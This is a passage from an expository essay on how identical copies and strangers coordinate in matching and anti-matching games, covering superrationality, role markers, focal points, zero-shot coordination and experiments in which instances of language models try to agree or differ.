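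The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their makers' servers, and both scored above 0 in nearly every game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and a public goods game, and between 0.86 and 1 in the other four games, including the anti-matching game.

An average of 0.86 is too high for players with nothing to tell them apart. The ceiling of 0 applies only to two options, because with more options the rule scales gains and losses differently. If two players each pick one of ten options at random, they differ nine times out of ten. Each success scores 1 and each failure −1, so they average 0.8. With *k* options, the best average for identical players is 1 − 2/*k*, assuming that every way of differing scores the same. Across games with two to ten options, this comes to about 0.57.

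Something probably distinguished the two instances. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying them "as Players 1 and 2", but later attribute the small models' failures to the lack of any "player index to break the tie". They don't print the prompts, so the contradiction can't be resolved from the paper. A player number would explain the high scores, and so would a payoff table that made one instance the row player and the other the column player.

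If the instances did have role markers, the two commercial models succeeded because their instances used the markers and broke the tie between "1 says A, 2 says B" and its reverse in the same way, as UDT1.1 requires. They would not have overcome the limit on copies without markers. The small models' failures would also be more surprising, because the prompt contained a clue they could have used to solve the game.

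The matching results are also hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group of models that didn't know they faced a copy. Two instances may match because each reasons about its copy, or because both would favour the same option anyway.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the small models in games between teams of two or three instances. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every game. (Testing the two commercial models as well would have cost too much.)

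### Changing one line of the prompt

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, varied the role marker directly. They first extend the limits on copies to any number of agents and options. If *N* agents draw independently from the same distribution over *K* options, then

P(all choose the same) ≤ 1

P(all choose differently) ≤ (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

As in the penny games, agents match most often when they are all certain to choose the same option, and differ most often when they choose evenly at random among the options. Two agents with eight options differ at most 7/8 of the time, and three agents with three options all differ at most 2/9 of the time. Changing the model, shared prompt or temperature cannot raise these limits.

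A second result covers two agents with different distributions. Let *o* be the overlap between them, found by taking the smaller of the two agents' probabilities for each option and adding these up. Then

P(same) ≤ *o*

P(different) ≤ 1 − *o*²/*K*

The agents can be sure of agreeing only if *o* is 1 and sure of differing only if *o* is 0. A permanent difference between the agents, such as a tendency to choose different colours, therefore helps them differ but makes it harder for them to agree. To do both reliably, agents have to use their differences when they need to differ and ignore them when they need to agree.

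In the experiments, two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In one version, an agent took a target only if the other agent chose a different one in that step. In another, they took a target only if both chose it. Both agents followed "Theory of Scene", instructions to work out a division of labour from what both can see and then take the part that belongs to their own role.

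The researchers kept these instructions fixed and changed only the line of the prompt that describes the agent's role. The table shows how often the agents took all eight targets, over 150 attempts in each case.

| Role descriptions | Had to differ, temperature 0 | Had to differ, temperature 0.7 | Had to agree, either temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.7% | 12.7% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
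| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

When the agents had identical descriptions and ran at temperature 0, they always succeeded if they had to agree, but succeeded only once in 150 attempts if they had to differ. This is very close to what Angluin's theorem implies for deterministic copies. The match isn't perfect, because the agents took something in about a fifth of their steps, so they didn't always behave identically.

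The labels "A0" and "A1" distinguish the agents as well as "Leader" and "Follower" do, but they worked slightly less well at temperature 0. The titles "Leader" and "Follower" may have made it more obvious who should take what.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can't replace a distinction between the agents, which is true of their agents but not of copies in general. Two agents that each picked uniformly at random among the remaining targets would sometimes collide but still finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. With the temperature raised to 0.7, the model finished only 12.7% of the time, and raising it to 1 did no better. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and still arrive at the same target nearly every time, so a high temperature is a poor way to randomize its choice. The instructions may have made this worse by telling each agent to act on its role, which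 was the same for both.

Role markers don't help agents that have no shared rule for using them. In the version with coloured balls, agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning never finished at temperature 0 when they had to choose different balls, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both went for the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

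### Predicting the other agent

Yuan and colleagues compared Theory of Scene, in which agents aren't asked to predict each other, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a method in which each agent predicts the other's next choice and gives the best reply. All the agents had role labels and ran at temperature 0.7. In one variation, the second agent saw the list of targets in reverse order.

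| Method | Same list: differ | Same list: agree | Reversed list: differ | Reversed list: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 41% | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| Predict and reply | 73% | 87% | 85% | 1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

With the same list, prediction helped the agents differ but made them worse at agreeing. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to agree and only about 30% when they had to differ. Best-reply reasoning has this problem with any copy you have to differ from. If you expect your copy to take the red ball, you take the blue one, but your copy reasons the same way and also takes the blue one, so both predictions are wrong.

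Reversing one agent's list reversed the results for step-by-step reasoning. Agents that tended to take the first target now started from opposite ends, so they nearly always succeeded at choosing different targets and never at choosing the same one. The agents using Theory of Scene often sorted the targets by name, which gave them an order both could reconstruct.

These agents acted repeatedly and could recover from a collision on the next step. Their success rates are therefore higher than they would be in a one-shot game such as Bunthut's.

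### Focal points for models and people

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave language models the same lists and the same picking, guessing and matching tasks that Bardsley and colleagues had given people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

The main comparison covers seven open models from three developers, so it is better evidence about coordination between different models than between copies of one model. Aharon and colleagues multiply the coordination index by the number of options. The result is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals the number of options if everyone chooses the same one.

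The models converged more than people when they were only picking, but their advantage shrank when they had to guess or match. On the matching task, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People pick in varied ways and converge when they have a reason to. Models give similar answers even when they are only picking, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an attempt to coordinate. Restricting the comparison to models from one family raised the index further, because their answers varied even less.

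On the Nottingham questions, people drew on several kinds of salience, while GPT-oss-120B, the model whose choices the researchers classified, mostly chose options that were central in some way. This may explain why the models fell behind. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people on both sets of questions, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The models evidently had the cultural knowledge they needed but didn't use it until the prompt mentioned culture.

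More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate and sometimes made them worse at it. GPT-oss-120B often produced long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on a list the researchers had shuffled. Schelling's advice to stop at the most obvious clue seems to suit models as well as people.

Position worked better as a clue in a game similar to Isoni and colleagues' disk game. Two players each assigned every disk on a board to one player or the other, and both were penalized for each disk they assigned differently. When matched against choices that students had made in an earlier study, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that assigns each disk to the nearer player.

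### Zero-shot coordination and Other-Play

Researchers who train programs to cooperate ran into the problem of arbitrary conventions before language models became common. They usually trained an agent by *self-play*, in which it plays with copies of itself and learns whatever scores highest. Such agents can cooperate extremely well with their copies while relying on conventions that no other agent shares.

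In *zero-shot coordination*, agents from independent developers first meet in the test and must succeed without further training. Hayler and colleagues explain that the developers may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but not on how to play the particular game. They measure success by *cross-play*, the score when agents from separate training runs play together.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). An agent trains with a copy of itself whose options have been renamed at random by one of the game's symmetries. In the colour game, where matching on red scores 10 and matching on any of the other three colours scores 12, an agent that always picks blue then meets copies that pick blue, yellow or green equally often, so its expected score is 4. No symmetry renames red, so an agent that always picks red always matches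 its copy and scores 10. Training therefore leads the agent to pick red, which is also what Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's theorist would advise. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* describes Other-Play as an application of the same argument.

Other-Play doesn't specify which policy to choose when several are equally good. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues raised this problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). Goyal and Janssen's projection problem is an example. After two agents from different developers match on one of two unnamed levers, one may have learned to repeat its choice and the other to switch. Treutlein and colleagues added a method for breaking ties, but developers who all adopt it have agreed on another convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such agreements.

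A later method, off-belief learning, has an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. This stops the agent from relying on conventions its partner may not share. According to Hayler and colleagues, it also stops the agent from using conventions the two players have established during the game.

Specially trained agents now do well with new partners in Hanabi, a demanding cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The best zero-shot methods score above 24 out of 25. Experienced human players score above 20, and the strongest language models in a 2026 comparison averaged around 15.

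### Levers with scrambled numbers

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a matching game in which the players have no shared names for the levers they choose between. Two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and score a point whenever they choose the same one. Each sees the levers under its own private numbering, so "lever 1" may mean different levers to the two players. Each also sees the other's past choices, translated into its own numbering.

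Because the instances have different roles, one player can keep its first lever while the other copies it. They then match a fifth of the time in the first round and always after that, for an average of 9.2 points. Without roles, they could use loop avoidance until they match and then keep choosing the same lever, for an average of about 8.7. When each model played with another instance of itself, GPT-5.2 scored 7.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 6.1. Both scored much higher than the 2 points expected from choosing at random, but lower than the average for either method.

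The researchers also asked models to write programs that would play the game. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that two players who copy each other will keep swapping levers. It proposed that a player should start with lever 1, copy the other player after seeing a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay put. This would work if both players numbered the levers the same way. But each player has its own numbering, so unless they happen to start on the same lever, both see a higher number and copy. After this swap, each sees a lower number and stays where it is for the rest of the game. Such players therefore match only if they start on the same lever, which gives 2 points on average. The six programs that Claude wrote averaged 2.3 points when each played with a copy of itself.

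### One model, several conventions

Instances of one model can also write programs that are incompatible with each other. In another game in Hayler and colleagues' study, two vehicles start at opposite ends of a tunnel, part of which only one can enter at a time. Their starting positions give the players different roles, but the players still need to settle which role goes first. One of Claude's programs makes the vehicle heading right wait, while one of GPT-5.2's gives it priority. Each program works when both vehicles use it. If the vehicle heading right uses Claude's program and the one heading left uses GPT-5.2's, both wait forever.

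Players lose a point for every turn until both are through. Claude's programs lost 5 points on average when playing with copies of themselves, and 68 when playing with another program that Claude had written separately. Two runs of the same model are therefore not always copies in the philosophers' sense. They start with the same probabilities, but random draws can lead them to different policies.

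### Being told that the other player is a copy

A game called Cat & Dog tests what a model does with the knowledge that it faces a copy. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. A correct guess by Bob earns both players 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. (Either can instead end the game for a point or less.)

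"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so the players face a matching game in which each chooses a whole policy. Copies that break the tie in the same way can use the light and get 10 points, while strangers with no way to choose should remove the wall and settle for 5.

At first, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it played Alice. After Hayler and colleagues added a sentence saying that the other player was an identical instance of the same model, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Instead, it turned on the light for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to tell them apart. Other models also relied more on a convention, and several coordinated less well as a result.

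GPT-5.2 had reason to expect its copy to behave as it did, but its own behavior was inconsistent. Alice and Bob also read different prompts, as the two copies do in Wei Dai's game, so both instances have to settle on the same policy for the two roles. Gemini 3 Pro managed this with itself because it regularly took "light on" to mean "cat", but the same habit made it an unreliable partner for other models.

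Hayler and colleagues made the models safer by adding instructions not to rely on any convention that could just as well be reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had lost an average of 0.75 points a game when playing itself, then removed the wall every time and earned 5. GPT-5.2 went from 4.5 points to 5. Models from four developers also earned 5 in every pairing. This is probably the best available result for unrelated players, but two copies with a consistent tie-breaking rule give up 5 points a game by following these instructions.

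## Are agreement and symmetry-breaking one problem?

When two instances of a model read identical prompts, they could agree every time and almost never differ. Yet with two players and two options, agreeing and differing are the same task under different names. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* turns this contrast into a challenge to theories of rational choice, which one can set out in numbered steps:

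1. The matching and anti-matching penny games differ only in what one player's options are called.
2. Rational choice does not depend on what options are called.
3. So rational players can secure as much in one game as in the other.
4. Copies who reason superrationally are certain to win the matching game, but win the anti-matching game at most half the time.
5. So either superrational reasoning is not rational, or one of the premises (1, 2 and 4) is false.

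Shimi first took the post to mean that an agent who can solve one game should be able to solve the other (step 3). Bunthut denied holding this view. Bunthut thinks the copies reason correctly in both games, and rejects premise 2 instead.

### Renaming the copy's choices

Premise 1 is true of the payoff tables. In the formal definition that Goranko and colleagues use, no option belongs to more than one player, so player 1's heads and player 2's heads are two different options. The definition does not include the fact that they share a name, so under this definition the two penny games are the same game.

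Premise 4, however, also assumes that the other player is a copy, which is not part of the table. If you play the matching game against a copy who doesn't randomise, renaming the copy's options changes both the table and what the copy says. You are then playing the anti-matching game against someone who reliably says the opposite of what you say, so you still win every time.

| | Other player says the same word as you | Other player says the opposite word |
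|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-matching game | 0 | 1 |

Renaming moves you from the top left of this table to the bottom right, where the payoff is the same. Premise 4 compares the top left with the bottom left, and no renaming turns one into the other. The same holds if the copies toss independent coins, because each copy says heads with the same probability *p* as you, and renaming changes that probability to 1 − *p*.

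This seems the best answer to the argument. Premise 1 is false for the situations that premise 4 compares. We can keep premise 2, because renaming everything in the situation changes nobody's prospects.

One participant in the discussion came close to this answer. They argued that for a superrational player who can't randomise, each game has only two possible outcomes, and the players win in both outcomes of the matching game and lose in both outcomes of the anti-matching game. The games look alike only if you also count cases like "I say heads and my copy says tails", which can't happen. Bunthut replied that describing the game takes only conditional statements, and that "if you say heads and your copy says tails, you each get 1" is true in the same way as "if 1 + 1 = 3, the circle can be squared". This is a fair defence of the table as a statement of the rules, but it gives the player no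 reason to care about cells that can't come up, and without those cells the two games have different payoffs.

Another participant objected, in more mathematical terms, that two structures are equivalent only if some pairing of their elements preserves everything that matters about them, and a bare list of new names needn't do that. The participant compared this to rings, which are systems of elements that can be added and multiplied. If every ring must contain the symbols "0" and "1" in their usual roles, then swapping the two symbols no longer gives a ring. The solution is to record separately which element plays the role of zero, and to keep that record attached to the element when its name changes. A game could likewise include a record of which option each player knows as "heads", much like the pairing in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's definition.

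Bunthut answered that one can make any two games different by choosing what an equivalence must preserve, and that doing so explains nothing. If the post had argued that the right move in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on sunspots, someone could have added sunspots to the game's description in the same way.

This is a good reply to anyone who adds structure only to rescue a theory. But if you face a copy, you can use the pairing between its options and yours to work out how likely each of your options is to win. You can't use the number of sunspots this way unless it affects what the other player does.

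If the copy counts as part of the problem, a causal agent who plays against a copy of himself and a functional agent who plays against a copy of herself face different opponents, so it isn't obvious that their winnings are comparable. A similar difficulty arises in Skalse (2021), which gives a recipe for constructing a problem case for any decision theory. This might suggest that every theory is outperformed by another in some problem. One response, which depends on what makes two decision problems equivalent, would defeat the argument but would also change how philosophers compare decision theories in familiar cases, including Newcomb's problem.

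### Whether players may use names

A stricter reading of premise 2 forbids players from basing a choice on a name. Goranko and colleagues adopt this rule for players who rely on pure rationality and share no conventions. They write that such players might come from different galaxies.

Under the stricter rule, step 3 follows, but premise 4 fails. Bunthut's player says heads because it comes first in the alphabet, which a player who may not use names can't do. Copies with independent coins then win half the time in either game, so the contradiction disappears. The relabelling argument therefore works only if players may not use names in premise 2 but may use them in premise 4.

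Schelling would reject the stricter rule, because it makes players give up a win they could have had. His working assumption, which Sugden quotes, is that "some rule must be used if success is to exceed coincidence". The best rule the players can find is then rational, whatever its rationale. Gauthier took the opposite position, that utility maximisers can't use information that isn't already in the utilities. Sugden objects that Gauthier states this as doctrine without arguing for it.

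A payoff table has no room for labels, but that doesn't show that rational players must ignore them. Sugden warns against settling questions about what is rational by definition. He is discussing payoffs, and holds that a theory may call any strategy rational as long as it can justify doing so. The same goes for labels, so anyone who says rational players should ignore them needs a reason beyond the definition of a game.

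A theory that ignores labels fails Schelling's test in the matching game, because people do better when they don't follow it. It passes in the anti-matching game, because labels on the options don't help people choose differently, as the East Anglian students' choices among boxes showed. So a theory that lets players use labels will treat the two games differently, without inconsistency.

Copies only need to see the same name, while Schelling's players need one that stands out. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* suggests that the puzzle has a similar source. The copies are physically the same, and physical sameness can depend on the detailed makeup of the symbols they see, which game theory leaves out.

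### Role markers and signals

The participant who brought up traffic lights agreed that the reasoning in both penny games could be correct, but drew a different lesson, that one has to be careful about the assumptions. Game theorists freely rename options and renumber players because a game is a highly abstract description of a physical situation. When the players are copies, one has to check whether, in that situation, they and their surroundings are exactly the same as far as the players can tell. If each player can see a number, for example, the numbers serve as role markers.

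Premise 4 therefore holds only for copies that have no role markers, messages or private signals. This narrows the puzzle but doesn't solve it, because such copies still win one game and not the other.

Bunthut defended the restriction on the grounds that people reason about copies because copies are guaranteed to act alike. If the players can see their numbers, twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma needn't act alike either. Role markers would let players succeed in the anti-matching game, but they would also remove the guarantee that made superrationality attractive.

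Whether numbered copies should both cooperate depends on the payoffs. Suppose they choose a policy before seeing their numbers, as in UDT1.1. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each copy can expect 3 if both cooperate and an average of 2.5 if one cooperates and the other defects, so they still both cooperate. If the lone defector gets 10 instead of 5, the second policy averages 5 and is better. The copy assigned to cooperate then gets nothing, and may want to defect once it learns its number. This temptation doesn't arise in the anti-matching game, because both players always get the same payoff.

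The participant also thought that correlated equilibrium is usually a better model than Nash equilibrium, because real players are surrounded by signals. Without traffic lights, drivers might use some other signal. The participant suggested that this use of outside signals might explain divination, such as reading entrails. Nash equilibrium suits cases where players have no signals from outside the game.

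Bunthut was suspicious of such signals because they are "already semantic", meaning that they reach the players with a meaning attached. The suspicion has some basis, since a device that tells one driver "go" and the other "stop" both distinguishes the drivers and tells them what to do. Red and green lights with no agreed meaning would only distinguish them. The drivers would still have to agree on either "stop on red" or "stop on green", which would work equally well.

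Bunthut was also surprised that simple learners reach correlated equilibria easily, since adding signals to a game should make it more complicated. But the learners use past play as their signal, and the participant replied that they need to remember only a few numbers. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* extends the point to logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. When inductors of similar strength play a game repeatedly, they approach its correlated equilibria.

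In the penny games, players who converge to a correlated equilibrium are guaranteed only to do at least as well as coin-tossers. In the anti-matching game, a player told to say heads has reason to disobey unless the other player is at least as likely to have been told tails as heads. The same holds, with heads and tails swapped, for a player told to say tails. Adding the two conditions gives P(differ) ≥ P(match), so every correlated equilibrium wins at least half the time. But mixing evenly is itself a correlated equilibrium, and it wins exactly half the time.

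### Expecting less of rationality

Bunthut's own response is to accept that the games differ and to lower one's expectations. According to *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, many people judged theories that control an algorithm's output by their hopes for rationality. They hoped that common knowledge of rationality would lead to outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, or to a solution that always exists and is unique. Superrationality fails to deliver these even in the symmetric games it was made for. In the anti-matching game copies fall short of the best outcome, and in the matching game they have two solutions.

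Shimi asked how classical game theory was any neater. Bunthut answered that changing the labels makes no difference there. This is true, but only because the classical theory lists three equilibria for each penny game and doesn't choose among them. It doesn't guarantee the best outcome either, since it can't recommend that the footballers go right. Superrationality is less tidy in that one has to know how the players' options correspond before applying it, but it guarantees that copies win the matching game.

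Bunthut is right that no future theory will make copies sure of winning the anti-matching game if they see exactly the same things and can't communicate. But no theory could be at fault for that, because a theory of rational choice can only recommend what is available, and the outcome heads–tails isn't available to such copies.

### One principle for both games

The case for treating the two tasks as one starts with Gauthier's 1975 paper, which Sugden credits with first recognizing that matching games and Hi-Lo are linked and that the link might explain focal points. Gauthier had the players choose between seeking the salient option and ignoring salience, which turns a matching game into one with a single best outcome.

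Gauthier didn't apply this to anti-matching games, but one can. If heads is the salient word, "seek" means saying heads and "ignore" means saying a word at random. Players with role markers can also describe a joint plan in which player 1 says the salient word and player 2 says the other one. The table gives the chance of winning.

| Game | Both seek, or both follow the plan | Only one does | Both ignore |
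|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Anti-matching, no role markers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Anti-matching, role markers | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With role markers, the anti-matching game looks exactly like the matching game. Without them, players who follow the same method ignore the labels, which is roughly what people do. So Gauthier's device covers both games, provided the players use only the descriptions they have.

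Sugden considers this proviso one of the paper's lasting contributions. To choose an action, a person must have some description of it, which needn't be the one a game theorist would find natural. The description "Say the word my copy doesn't say" is clear to an onlooker but useless to a player who can't find out which word that is.

This suggests a single principle, that players should follow the best joint policy they can express in terms of what they can distinguish. Haller and Crawford's attainable strategies, team reasoning and UDT1.1 all come close to it. Copies who follow it get the best results possible with each resource. In the anti-matching game, for instance, they should randomize evenly over the words if they have no role markers, but with markers, players 1 and 2 should choose different words.

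The alphabetical rule that Goranko and colleagues mention also covers both games if the players have numbers, giving heads–heads in the matching game and heads–tails in the anti-matching game. But Goranko and colleagues treat the rule as an agreement made in advance, not as a requirement of reason.

Their caution points to a weakness in the proposed principle, which often leaves several policies tied. Choosing among them is a focal-point problem. With role markers, the anti-matching game has two equally good policies, and only copies can count on choosing the same one. Two strangers who each pick a policy at random will pick the same one half the time, so role markers alone don't raise their chance of winning above 1/2. To do better, both need to find the same assignment of roles more natural, as people did when each player had one disc nearer their own base.

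Anti-matching without role markers is the exception, because it has only one best policy, the even mix. The focal-point problem therefore returns exactly when the players have enough information to do better than chance.

### Correlative and complementary coordination

The case for separating the tasks is strongest when people must divide roles or resources. In *The Origins of Unfairness*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses game theory to study how social categories such as gender, race and religion help solve coordination problems. She distinguishes *correlative* coordination, where people succeed by acting alike, from *complementary* coordination, where they succeed by doing different things that fit together, as in a division of labour.

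The distinction matters because social categories are useful mainly for complementary coordination. For example, random pairs might play the penny games in a large population where half the people are visibly type A and half type B. In the matching game, everyone can always win by saying heads, so knowing types doesn't help. In the anti-matching game, people who ignore types can win only half the time. If A says heads and B says tails whenever the two types meet, mixed pairs always win. Pairs of the same type still have to toss coins, so they win half the time. Since half the pairs are mixed, the overall success rate rises to 3/4.

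Everyone gains from such a convention in the penny games, where both words pay the same. If one role pays more, the same type gets it every time under the convention, whereas a traffic light or a coin toss would share it between the types. A review of *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes gender roles as merely conventional, but notes that in most societies they give unequal access to power, which allows unfairness to persist.

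O'Connor models the division of resources with the *Nash demand game*. It works like Schelling's question about claiming parts of $100, except that players whose demands are incompatible each get a fallback called the disagreement point. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this game has both correlative and complementary equilibria. If the resource is worth 10 and both fallbacks are 0, the players can use up the whole resource by both demanding 5, or by one demanding 6 and the other 4.

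Copies can be sure of reaching the 5–5 division but not the 6–4 division, so a single game can involve both kinds of coordination. O'Connor represents differences in power by giving the players different disagreement points, or fallbacks. Such a difference also works as a role marker that makes an unequal division easy to coordinate on, because copies who know which of them has the better fallback can follow the policy "whoever has the better fallback demands 6".

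### What "one problem" can mean

Much of the disagreement between Bunthut and Shimi comes from using "the same problem" in different senses. Bunthut meant that the games have the same payoff structure. They do with two players and two options, but not with three options or in the natural extension to three players.

Agreement and symmetry-breaking don't need the same resources, although Shimi meant that they do. Copies in the penny games need shared labels to agree, but to be sure of choosing differently they also need some difference between themselves. Shimi also pointed out that the two tasks are not equivalent in many settings where processes can communicate, so the result isn't limited to players in separate rooms. Which task is harder depends on the setting, because differing can be easier than agreeing for processes with distinct identities when one of them may crash.

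Tasks can be the same in one of these senses and different in the other. The demand game has a single payoff structure, but its solutions need different resources. Matching games with two and with ten options have different payoff structures, but copies need only shared labels to solve either. Even when agreement and symmetry-breaking need different resources, one problem can require both. Players who fail to match on two unnamed options have to break the symmetry before they can agree, and strangers with role markers have to agree on a policy before they can be sure of choosing differently.

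The same principle of choice applies to both games if players should follow the best joint policy they can express, but this kind of unity is easy to achieve. Sugden wants to go further and drop Gauthier's division between coordination and cooperation, so that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Hi-Lo would both ask what they should do together. A principle that general explains little about what is special to agreeing or to differing.

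The principle also gives odd results in the two penny games. Without role markers, it prescribes a definite strategy for each player of the anti-matching game, which is to toss a coin, but in the matching game it leaves heads and tails tied. Yet copies always win the matching game once they have a way to break the tie, and they lose the anti-matching game half the time even when they follow the principle perfectly.
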